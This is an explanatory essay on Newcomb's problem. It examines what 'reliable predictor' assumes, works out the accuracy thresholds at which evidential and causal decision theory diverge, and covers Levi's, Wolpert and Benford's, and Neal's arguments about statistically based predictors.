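# Reliable Predictors in Decision Theory: Accuracy, Trust and Source Code

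## What are these thought experiments, and what do they assume about the predictor?

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning a person or program that has to make a choice, should choose given its beliefs and desires. Several of its best-known thought experiments include a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. For example, the predictor might fill a box with money or leave it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. By the time the agent chooses, it cannot change what the predictor did. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether a rational agent should still care that the predictor's action depended on the forecast, and both sides usually begin by assuming that the predictor is accurate and honest.

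### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the original case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent who wants only to get as much money as possible can take box B alone (one-boxing) or both box A and box B (two-boxing). Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent cannot see which. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in box B if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box.

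| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's predictor is a friendly being from another planet with advanced science. The chooser has "enormous confidence" in its power to predict, because it has often predicted this person's choices and has never, as far as the person knows, been wrong. It has also often been right about other people facing these same boxes, many of them similar to the person now choosing. Nozick concluded only that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct. He gave no percentage and did not make the being infallible. He retold the story in 1974 as a guest in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column in *Scientific American*. There he suggested that the being might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures people's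 brain states to test a theory of terrestrial psychology.

The argument for one-boxing uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case using the same amounts in pounds and an agent who is 95% confident in the forecast. If the agent one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.95, so one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. If the agent two-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.05, so two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. The argument can also be made without arithmetic. Nearly all previous one-boxers left with a million and nearly all previous two-boxers with a thousand, and the agent can choose which group to join.

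The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. Whatever the predictor expected, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, as either column of the table shows. One option dominates another when it is better however the rest of the world turns out. Nozick's point was that two principles most theorists accept, maximising expected utility and taking the dominant option, conflict here. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford restate this point in *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* (2009). The textbook illustrates the dominance argument with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice is better. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without looking.

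Whether one act dominates the other depends on how one draws the table. If the columns are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, so neither act is better in both columns. Many readers of *Scientific American* wrote in to argue that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the act has no bearing on the probability of each column, a rule that disqualifies the original table. Nozick had tried that rule in 1969 and given it up because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them to the scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but he reasons that going to graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, so he picks baseball.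 Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it. If the agent's choice is related to the money in box B in the same way, the agent should take both boxes. Nozick held this view with some unease. He granted that Newcomb's case is less clear than the gene case, and that anyone who argues from the gene to the boxes must explain why it is less clear.

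Two-boxers accept that they will almost certainly leave with $1,000. They reply that the million was there for one-boxers because of what the predictor saw beforehand, and that one-boxers then passed up another $1,000. The textbook compares this to air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying a business-class ticket. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, whatever reasoning led to it. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, so two-boxers cannot complain that the game punishes them for being rational.

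### Four theories and their verdicts

Philosophers developed the two arguments into two general theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that it would be the best news to learn it had performed. Learning that it had one-boxed would be excellent news, since the million would then almost certainly be there, so an EDT agent one-boxes. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act it expects to cause the best outcome. Nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out, so a CDT agent gives the million the same probability whichever act it is considering, concludes that two-boxing yields $1,000 more, and takes both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

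These usual verdicts have exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares mention refinements of EDT under which the agent two-boxes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, points out that a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing if it could do so before the prediction, because the commitment would then cause the predictor to fill the box, so the dispute is about what to do after the prediction has been made.

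Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. On their account, the predictor made its forecast by running an accurate model of how the agent decides. The agent's procedure in effect runs twice, once when the predictor models it and once when the agent faces the boxes, and the two runs can differ only through error. So an FDT agent one-boxes. In Nozick's gene case, it would go to graduate school, because a gene does not model anyone's reasoning, whereas an ordinary EDT agent would take up baseball.

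Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the online forum LessWrong in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. A policy specifies what the agent would do after each possible observation. From that earlier standpoint, the agent expects box B to be full if its policy is to one-box and empty if its policy is to two-box, so a UDT agent also one-boxes. EDT, FDT and UDT give the same answer in Newcomb's problem but can give different answers in other cases, for instance when the agent can see into both boxes before choosing.

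### How opinion divides

Nozick reported that nearly all his friends and students found the answer obvious but split almost evenly over what it was. Newcomb was a one-boxer, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Of the first 148 letters that magazine readers sent to Gardner, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, five recommended some form of cheating, 13 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that assuming such a predictor leads to a contradiction.

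Professional philosophers lean the other way. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a 2020 survey of the profession. Of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results* (respondents could pick more than one). Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The margin was much wider among 48 decision theorists, 73% to 21%, according to a breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The survey question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" and did not specify how accurate the predictor is or how it works, so respondents presumably answered for whichever version they had learned.

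### Five assumptions in one predictor

The versions do differ, and comparing them shows how much the phrase "reliable predictor" covers.

The most obvious assumption is that the predictor is accurate. The relevant accuracy is the probability that the prediction is right given the agent's actual choice, and writers usually assume that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Nozick gave no figure and said only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) uses a predictor that has been right 90% of the time, and notes the change in a footnote. Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* the predictor has run 67 experiments without an error, and in Yudkowsky's version the agent has watched it predict correctly in a thousand games. A run of successes is evidence of accuracy but does not guarantee it. Overall accuracy,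 the share of correct predictions across all agents, is not a safe substitute either, because it can be high even when the predictor is very bad at identifying two-boxers, as long as few people two-box.

An accurate predictor can still be dishonest. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor "claims to have placed" the million according to the rule, but it could predict the agent's choice perfectly and still lie about placing the money. Nozick's chooser doesn't have to rely on such a claim, because Nozick stipulated that the chooser knows the rule.

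The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a separate assumption that the agent knows all the features of the problem. Nozick went further and assumed that the being knows that the chooser knows, "and so on". An agent who didn't know these features couldn't take the predictor's accuracy into account. Someone who thinks the predictor is a guesser or a fraud has no reason, even under EDT, to leave $1,000 behind. It also matters when the agent learns about the prediction. In the textbook's version, a demon scanned the agent's brain last night without the agent knowing, so the agent had no chance to prepare.

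The thought experiments also usually assume that the predictor finishes before the agent chooses. Nick Bostrom drops this assumption in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, where the predictor moves first about half the time and otherwise waits to see what the agent takes and fills box B accordingly. A CDT agent who knew that the predictor was waiting would one-box, since that choice would cause the million to appear. Even a prediction made before the choice can come before or after the agent starts thinking about the problem. Several of Gardner's correspondents said that they would try to settle on one box if the being made its forecast after they had started thinking, and would take both if it had made the forecast earlier. Some of those who planned to settle on one box hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

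Writers most often leave unstated the assumption that the agent knows nothing about itself that would make the predictor's accuracy rate inapplicable to it. Nozick dealt with part of this by making many of the earlier players similar to the chooser, and by having the predictor leave box B empty whenever it foresees that the chooser will let a random event decide. Arbital's predictor can instead foresee the coin flip. But suppose the agent has studied the predictor's method, or knows that it tends to change its own mind at the last second in a way that a brain scan from the night before would miss. The 99% figure then applies only to other people. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, similarly complained that one-boxers calculate the average payoff of people who one-box, when the question is what this individual would get from each choice. The agent needs a probability for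 its own case, and deriving one from the predictor's record requires an argument.

### From Nozick's being to Omega, and from people to programs

On LessWrong, the predictor is called Omega. LessWrong's page on the term describes a hypothetical superintelligence that some authors treat as a perfect predictor and others as an almost perfect one. It compares Omega to Laplace's demon, the imaginary intellect that knows the state of every particle and can calculate the future from it. Writers who use the name generally also assume that Omega is honest. Arbital adds further conditions: Omega leaves before the agent chooses, it never plays with the same person twice, and box A bursts into flames if the agent leaves it behind, so that nobody else can collect the $1,000. Each condition removes an extra reason the agent might have had for its choice.

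The chooser also changed. Nozick's predictor was a being that measured brains. Yudkowsky treated the agent's decision as the output of a computation, which a second computation can reproduce, so the agent could easily be modeled as a program. LessWrong's *Perfect Predictor* describes attempts to make the thought experiments more realistic in this way, using computational agents with access to other agents' source code, the complete program that determines what an agent does with each input. Anyone who has a deterministic program's source code and knows what input it will get can in principle find out what it will do by running it. The predictor's accuracy can then follow from how it works, so it doesn't have to rest on a track record. This method can fail if the run takes longer than the predictor has, or if the program looks up the forecast and does the opposite.

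### Granting a stipulation and examining it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says decision theory should address all possible decision problems, not only realistic ones. This is the usual reply, and a fair one, to the many people who dismiss Newcomb's problem because no such predictor exists. The textbook answers that the problem brings out whether rational choice involves causation at all, and that a case where a choice is evidence of something it cannot influence is useful for this even if nobody ever faces it. The textbook also describes a milder, more believable case, in which a prisoner deciding whether to confess is 80% confident that a like-minded partner will do whatever he does.

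But this reply applies only to possible problems, so someone has to check that this one is possible. If Gardner's four correspondents were right about the contradiction, there would be no correct choice. The stipulation may also leave out details needed to determine the correct choice. A being could have a perfect record by inferring choices from brain scans, running a copy of the agent, or secretly waiting to see what the agent takes, and it is not obvious that the agent should choose the same way in all three cases.

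A reader accepts that the predictor is 99% accurate because that is part of the thought experiment, but the agent can rely only on what it has seen and heard. If it is to give up a certain $1,000 because of a forecast, it needs grounds for trusting the predictor. How much trust it needs can be calculated from the payoffs, and with Newcomb's payoffs an EDT agent needs surprisingly little.

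## How accurate must the predictor be before the theories disagree?

With Newcomb's payoffs, an EDT agent and a CDT agent choose differently once the predictor is right slightly more than half the time.

### The threshold for EDT

Let r be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose for now that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. If an EDT agent one-boxes, the million is there with probability r, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r. If it two-boxes, it gets $1,000 for certain, and it gets the million as well if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 1 − r. Two-boxing is therefore worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r). One-boxing is worth more when

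1,000,000r > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r)

2,000,000r > 1,001,000

r > 0.5005

| Accuracy (r) | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | An EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | both boxes |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | either |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | one box |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | one box |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |

A predictor that tosses a fair coin has an accuracy of 0.5, and one that is right 501 times in 1,000 is accurate enough for expected value to favor taking one box. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner had done this calculation. They said they would take one box if the probability of a correct forecast was at least 0.5005, and they saw no paradox.

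The same steps work for any prizes. Call the small prize K and the large prize M. One-boxing is worth rM and two-boxing is worth K + (1 − r)M, so an EDT agent one-boxes when

r > 1/2 + K/(2M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. If the large prize is ten times the small one, say $10,000 against $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.55. If it is only twice as large, the threshold is 0.75. If the prizes are equal, an EDT agent has no reason to prefer taking one box, even with a perfect predictor.

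So far, each dollar has been worth the same to the agent however rich it already is. Suppose instead that the agent urgently needs $1,000, so the first thousand is worth half as much as a million, while an extra thousand on top of a million is worth practically nothing. If the million has a value of 1, one-boxing is worth r and two-boxing is worth 0.5r + (1 − r), so the threshold is two thirds.

William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to Gardner, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick answered that we measure how people value money by their choices among ordinary gambles, and two people can make the same choices there and still disagree about the boxes. A CDT agent takes both boxes as long as it prefers more money to less, so Riker's suggestion can't explain that agent's choice either.

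### Why accuracy does not move a CDT agent

The two theories use different probabilities. The philosopher Arif Ahmed gives the standard formulas. Under EDT, an agent weights the value of each outcome by its confidence in that outcome given that it performs the act. Under CDT, it weights the value by its confidence that the outcome would result if it performed the act. A CDT agent is equally confident, whichever act it considers, that the million would be there. Call that confidence p. Then

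value of one-boxing = 1,000,000p

value of two-boxing = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The difference is $1,000 whatever p is, and r doesn't appear in either line.

The predictor's accuracy can still affect p. Suppose r is 0.99 and the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two. It should then give box B an even chance of being full, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the agent is sure that it will two-box, p drops to 0.01 and the values are $10,000 and $11,000. A more accurate predictor can lower p for a committed two-boxer, but two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent has no reason to take only box B.

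One-boxers object to CDT that they end up richer than two-boxers, and that the gap grows as the predictor improves. Ian Wells defends CDT in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. He grants that one-boxing has the higher expected return when the predictor is reliable. But "expected return" here is value as EDT calculates it, so anyone who assumes that a rational agent maximises it has assumed that EDT is correct.

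Wells also has a counterpart to the business-class comparison, a game he calls Bluecomb. An observer looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if the agent seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually wins a million. Green, who does not, always takes both and usually wins $1,000. Improving the observer's eyesight would widen the gap in winnings without making Blue's choice any wiser. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem get rich in a similar way, because they tend to have whatever feature of the brain the predictor looks for.

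Wells acknowledges a limit to the comparison. Blue and Green know their own eye colour, so their choices give them no new evidence about what the observer saw, and an EDT agent would also take both boxes in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what the predictor found, and its own choice is evidence about that. Bluecomb shows that higher average winnings do not prove that a choice was rational, but a one-boxer can still hold that the evidence from the choice matters when the agent has no better evidence.

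UDT's calculation is the same as EDT's if r measures how well the forecast matches the agent's policy. An FDT agent can use r in this way only to the extent that the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling how the agent decides.

### When the predictor is better at spotting one group

A predictor may recognise one-boxers more easily than two-boxers, or the reverse. Let a be its accuracy for agents who one-box and b its accuracy for agents who two-box. One-boxing is then worth aM and two-boxing is worth K + (1 − b)M, so an EDT agent one-boxes when

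a + b > 1 + K/M

With Newcomb's payoffs, a + b must exceed 1.001 for the theories to disagree. One-boxers find the million with probability a and two-boxers with probability 1 − b, so one-boxers must be more likely to find it by over a tenth of a percentage point. An EDT agent will give up a guaranteed $1,000 for that small a difference, because an extra 0.1% chance of a million dollars has an expected value of $1,000.

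A predictor can therefore be very bad at recognising one-boxers and still be accurate enough for the theories to disagree. Suppose it catches every two-boxer but recognises only 1% of one-boxers, so that a is 0.01 and b is 1. One-boxers then get $10,000 on average and two-boxers get $1,000, even though 99% of one-boxers get nothing.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, stated the same condition as a requirement that the agent's estimates of the two accuracies average more than 0.5005. He used it to argue that the problem doesn't need a remarkable predictor, or any predictor at all. Suppose two people sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000. Each also receives $1 million if, and only if, the other declines the $1,000. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each person does better by taking the $1,000 whatever the other does, but both end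 up worse off if they both take it than if neither does. Neither can influence the other, but they may think somewhat alike, so each person's choice is evidence about the other's. Lewis argued that even an ordinary stranger may think enough like the agent to meet the condition.

If the two people are too unlike each other, or both choose at random, or the small prize is too large compared with the big one, the average falls below the threshold, and both theories recommend taking the thousand. Lewis would have taken it however alike the two people were. He used the threshold to show where the theories start to disagree, and he did not think that greater accuracy made one-boxing any more rational.

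### Levi's objection

Both a and b are probabilities of a forecast given a choice. People who call a predictor 99% accurate may mean something else. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that the usual argument for one-boxing depends on which they mean.

Accuracy can also mean overall accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right. Suppose that 99% of people two-box and that the predictor always predicts two-boxing, without looking at anyone. It is right 99% of the time, but it never fills box B, so one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. Here a is 0 and b is 1, so their sum is exactly 1, and an EDT agent takes both boxes despite the predictor's 99% accuracy.

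Accuracy can also mean the probability that a given forecast turns out right. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* attributes this version of the point to Levi. Even if 90% of the people predicted to one-box do so, the predictor may not have expected 90% of one-boxers to one-box. With 100,000 players, for example, a predictor that hardly ever forecasts one-boxing could be right in 90% of those forecasts and still fail to predict most of the one-boxers.

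| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 9 | 9,999 | 10,008 |
| Took both boxes | 1 | 89,991 | 89,992 |

The predictor expected ten people to one-box, and nine did. It expected the other 99,990 to two-box, and 89,991 did. Both forecasts are right 90% of the time, and unlike the predictor that always predicts two-boxing, this one has some skill. Yet only nine of the 10,008 one-boxers won the million, so one-boxers averaged about $899, while two-boxers averaged about $1,011. An EDT agent with no other information would therefore take both boxes.

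The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks the objection is easy to meet. A description of the problem can state that the predictor is accurate for one-boxers and for two-boxers, which is a natural way to describe its skill because it doesn't depend on how many people make each choice. Most writers do this, and the EDT calculation then works. But Levi's point still matters for an agent that has only seen the predictor's record, because the agent needs to know how the predictor did with each group. A thousand correct forecasts don't show that a predictor can recognise one-boxers if nobody in the thousand one-boxed.

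### Does the problem hide two different games?

Wolpert and Benford go further than Levi. They claim that people who disagree about how many boxes to take are thinking of two different games, and that nobody has said which of the two is Newcomb's problem.

In the first game, the agent chooses, and the predictor's accuracy then determines how probable each forecast is given that choice. An agent that expects to be predicted correctly does better by one-boxing. In the second game, the predictor determines how probable each forecast is, and the agent chooses without seeing the forecast, so the choice and the forecast are independent. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more. Wolpert and Benford represent each game as a Bayes net, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which, and prove that the two diagrams are incompatible. They argue that expected utility and dominance do not conflict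 in either game, and that the apparent paradox comes from switching between the games. On their account, the predictor's accuracy, which others had debated at length, is irrelevant to resolving it.

The condition on a and b makes the incompatibility easy to see. Suppose the predictor in the second game fills box B with probability p, whatever the agent is going to do. Then it is right about one-boxers with probability p and about two-boxers with probability 1 − p, so a + b = 1. A predictor that is 99% accurate about both groups has a + b = 1.98, which no value of p can produce. Levi's predictor, which always predicts "two", is playing the second game with p = 0. An EDT agent would also take both boxes in the second game, so the theories agree about that game.

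Neal objects that this makes the second game irrelevant, because a predictor whose forecast is independent of the choice has no skill, and Newcomb's problem is defined by that skill. He adds that two-boxers don't need the second game. A forecast can be statistically related to a choice without being caused by it, and a CDT agent can accept that the predictor is 99% accurate about both groups. The agent then uses its overall confidence that box B is full, rather than its confidence given each choice, because its choice has no effect on the box.

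Neal's reply seems right about two-boxers. The CDT calculation above assumed an accuracy of 0.99 and still favoured two-boxing by $1,000. Wolpert and Benford show that a skilled predictor's forecast cannot be independent of the choice, and some careless arguments for two-boxing may assume otherwise. But a careful two-boxer can agree with a one-boxer on every probability in the first game and still disagree about which of those probabilities should guide the choice.

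### Nozick on 60% accuracy and on certainty

In his 1969 essay, Nozick remarked that if the predictor were right with probability only 0.6, everyone would take both boxes, although one-boxing would still have the higher expected utility. He inferred that the expected-utility calculation does not explain why people are drawn to one box, and that much of the appeal comes from the near-certainty that the predictor is right. He declined to press one-boxers on the exact accuracy at which they would switch, because he was unsure how much force line-drawing arguments have.

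The remark was wrong as a claim about everyone. Gardner's correspondents who would one-box at 0.5005 would also do so at 0.6. People who take both boxes at 0.6 and one box at 0.99 might also be following EDT, if $1,000 matters enough to them. The agent who urgently needed $1,000, and whose threshold was two thirds, would choose this way. But someone who values each dollar equally would one-box at both levels under EDT and two-box at both under CDT, so neither theory allows them to switch.

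Slate reports that Nozick later found the same sort of instability by varying the small prize. Some two-boxers switch when it is $1, because they are willing to leave a dollar behind, and some one-boxers switch when it is $900,000, because they are not willing to leave that much. Neither theory predicts both changes when the predictor is 99% accurate. A CDT agent still takes the extra dollar, and an EDT agent still leaves the $900,000, because EDT's threshold for that prize is 0.95.

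In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed that a rational agent should give some weight to each way of calculating value. Suppose that the agent gives EDT's calculation a weight of w and CDT's a weight of 1 − w. It then one-boxes when

r > 1/2 + K/(2wM)

An agent that gives EDT and CDT equal weight takes one box when the small prize is $1,000 and the predictor is 60% accurate, but takes both boxes when the small prize is $900,000, however accurate the predictor is. Weighting the theories can produce the pattern that Nozick expected at 0.6, but only if the agent gives EDT almost no weight. If w, the weight on EDT, is 0.002, the threshold for the original prizes is 0.75, so the agent takes both boxes at 0.6 and one box at 0.99.

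In his 1969 essay, Nozick raised the infallible predictor as a difficulty for his own two-boxing view, but he did not settle it by making an exception. The essay is more hesitant than Wikipedia's article on the problem, which says he favoured one box if the predictor is infallible and both boxes otherwise. He granted that when the agent knows the forecast is correct, it is natural to reason that taking both boxes will bring $1,000 and taking one will bring a million, and so to take one. But he asked whether a two-boxer like himself really wanted to say that he would take one box if the predictor never errs and both if it errs once in 20 billion cases. He also asked how certainty could defeat the dominance argument, given that the money is already in the box or not.

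The expected values give no reason to make an exception for an infallible predictor. For an EDT agent, reducing the error rate from one in 20 billion to zero raises the value of one-boxing by a two-hundredth of a cent. For a CDT agent, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that treating an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one is irrational, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

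An agent that is certain the forecast is right knows that it will not leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing, and this difference gives some support for making the exception. The dominance argument compares what the agent will get with one of those two amounts, and it may seem odd to base a choice on an outcome the agent has ruled out. But a CDT agent asks what it would have received had it chosen differently, and that question has an answer even if the agent is certain that it won't choose differently. If box B is full and the agent takes it alone, box A still has $1,000 in it. Defending the exception therefore requires an argument that a choice should depend only on outcomes the agent thinks possible. If that argument works, it is hard to see why an outcome with a chance of one in 20 billion should count for much more than an impossible one.

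## Could a predictor using ordinary statistics be accurate enough?

A real-life version of Newcomb's problem would not need a nearly infallible predictor, because the theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Several philosophers have still doubted that anyone could face the problem. Arif Ahmed described even a case with a 90% accurate predictor as a science-fictional situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally take the story to specify. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life cases others had proposed and concluded that none was a genuine Newcomb's problem. He challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a case in full and explain convincingly how a rational person could come to treat the choice as strong evidence about what is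 in the box.

Neal quotes all three in his August 2026 paper and takes up Bermúdez's challenge. His predictor needs only existing technology. It relies on ordinary biographical facts, perhaps some crude brain measurements, and statistics on how different kinds of people choose.

### Predicting from group membership

Groups of people differ on average in almost everything. Philosophy graduate students presumably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if they didn't also differ in how often they take one box. A predictor can use such differences by sorting people into categories and finding out how each category tends to choose. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic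 centimetres. A fact can help predict a choice without influencing it. Height probably has little effect on anyone's reasoning, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women and men may choose differently.

Neal works through an example with two categories. One contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members one-box. The other contains 20%, and 55% of its members one-box. Out of every 100 people:

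| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Small group | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The simplest rule is to forecast that each person will do what most of their group does, which is to take two boxes in the large group and one box in the small group. The predictor is then right about 11 of the 15 one-boxers (73.3%) and 76 of the 85 two-boxers (89.4%). Its overall accuracy is 87%, only slightly better than the 85% it could get by forecasting two-boxing for everyone, but that forecast would be wrong about every one-boxer. The predictor's accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to 1.63, far above the 1.001 at which an EDT agent starts to take one box.

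Newcomb's problem usually has a single accuracy for both choices, and the predictor can achieve that by randomising. It still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small group, but now also for a random 13.9% of the large group. This raises its accuracy for one-boxers to 77.0% and lowers its accuracy for two-boxers to the same figure, the highest equal accuracy that these two groups allow. But overall accuracy drops from 87% to 77%, and the sum of the two accuracies drops from 1.63 to 1.54.

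The predictor also has to find out how often each group one-boxes. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, because people often behave differently when the money is real. Neal's predictor therefore deceives a first batch of participants. It claims an accuracy it doesn't yet have, perhaps bribing people to vouch for its record, and watches what the participants choose. If the results would support only a lower accuracy, it claims a lower figure to new participants and watches again, since people may choose differently when they hear a different figure. Neal expects the claimed and achievable accuracy to match at some figure above 0.5005, though he grants that the achievable accuracy could fall short of every claim until both reached 0.5. Once they match, the predictor can run honest rounds and build a true record.

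More facts about each person allow narrower categories and better forecasts, but they also require more data. Twenty yes-or-no facts define over a million categories, far too many to estimate by counting the people in each. A statistical model that assumes the facts and the choice interact only in pairs has 231 quantities to estimate. The predictor can use such a model to sort people into a few bands by their estimated probability of one-boxing, and then check on a fresh sample how often people in each band one-box.

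### What the agent must not know about itself

Neal makes explicit the usually unstated assumption that the accuracy rate applies to this particular agent. Given everything the agent knows, including private facts and the progress of its own deliberation, the probability that the forecast is right must still be r whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes.

The two-group example shows how easily this condition can fail. Suppose the agent knows the predictor's randomised rule.

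| What the agent knows about its group | Chance of the million if it one-boxes | Chance of the million if it two-boxes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 23% | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| It is in the large group | 13.9% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| It is in the small group | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that knows nothing about its group starts with a 20% chance of being in the small one. Eleven of the 15 one-boxers are in that group, so taking one box would raise the chance to 73%. Only nine of the 85 two-boxers are in it, so taking both would lower the chance to 11%. The choice is evidence about the agent's group, and the group determines how likely the box is to be full. An agent that knows its group learns nothing more about the box from its choice, so it should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT, whichever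 group it is in. This is true even though the predictor is still 77% accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers in the population.

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) tells a story with the same feature. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra interviews each contestant and predicts their choice with 99% accuracy. The first contestant, a working single parent, takes only the opaque box and wins a million dollars. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind. Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves muttering that she would have got nothing if she had taken only that box.

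Neal points out that the student was right to take both boxes, although the story is meant to make two-boxers look foolish. She knew what Cassandra had asked, and she knew from her classmates' scorn how philosophy students choose, so she could work out beforehand that the opaque box was almost certainly empty. Taking it alone would have lost her $1,000. Neal tries to repair the story by making her a new student who hasn't heard her classmates' views. If she thinks she is typical of them, her own choice is evidence of how they choose, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she might doubt that she is typical, and Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers.

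Viger and colleagues have an argument for one-boxing that doesn't depend on this story. They say a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions are coherent over time, so the interview and the choice are parts of a single process, like a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the club has hit the ball, but a golfer who plans to stop swinging at impact will hit the ball badly. Likewise, they argue, a contestant can't reliably get the million without being disposed to take one box and then doing so. The comparison fits a predictor that detects the disposition behind the choice, but it fits Cassandra's interview with the student poorly, because the student would have given the same answer about her studies whichever choice she went on to make.

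### How much ignorance is enough

If the predictor sorts people by brain volume or gene variants, few participants will know their category. For those who don't, Neal's condition holds exactly even if they know the rule and the statistics, provided they know nothing else that bears on their choice. Participants who do know their category may still not know how people in it choose. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first heard the problem, he wrongly assumed almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by forecasting that for everybody. Someone that uncertain about other people's choices can treat their own choice as evidence about people like them. A decision theorist who has seen the PhilPapers survey and knows that the predictor sorts people by profession is closer to the student's position.

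Neal calculates how much such knowledge would affect an agent who hears that the predictor is 70% accurate. If there are two equally large groups and the agent has no idea which choice is more common in either, the figure stays at 70% even when the agent knows its own group. If the groups contain 80% and 20% of the population, the figure becomes about 72% for an agent in the larger group and 63% for one in the smaller. Private facts can matter more. In one of Neal's calculations, an agent who knows that only one person in five shares a particular trait with it should put the accuracy at 56%, because a predictor can do well overall while doing badly with a minority.

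These departures break Neal's condition, but the theories still disagree. At 56% for each choice, the two accuracies add up to 1.12, which is above 1.001. The lowest total in Neal's tables is for an agent in the smaller group who begins with lopsided expectations about how both groups choose. The forecast for this agent has a 77% chance of being right if the agent one-boxes, but only a 29% chance if the agent two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is still worth about $769,000, compared with $714,000 for two-boxing. Self-knowledge removes the disagreement only when the choice then provides almost no further evidence about the prediction, as in the student's case.

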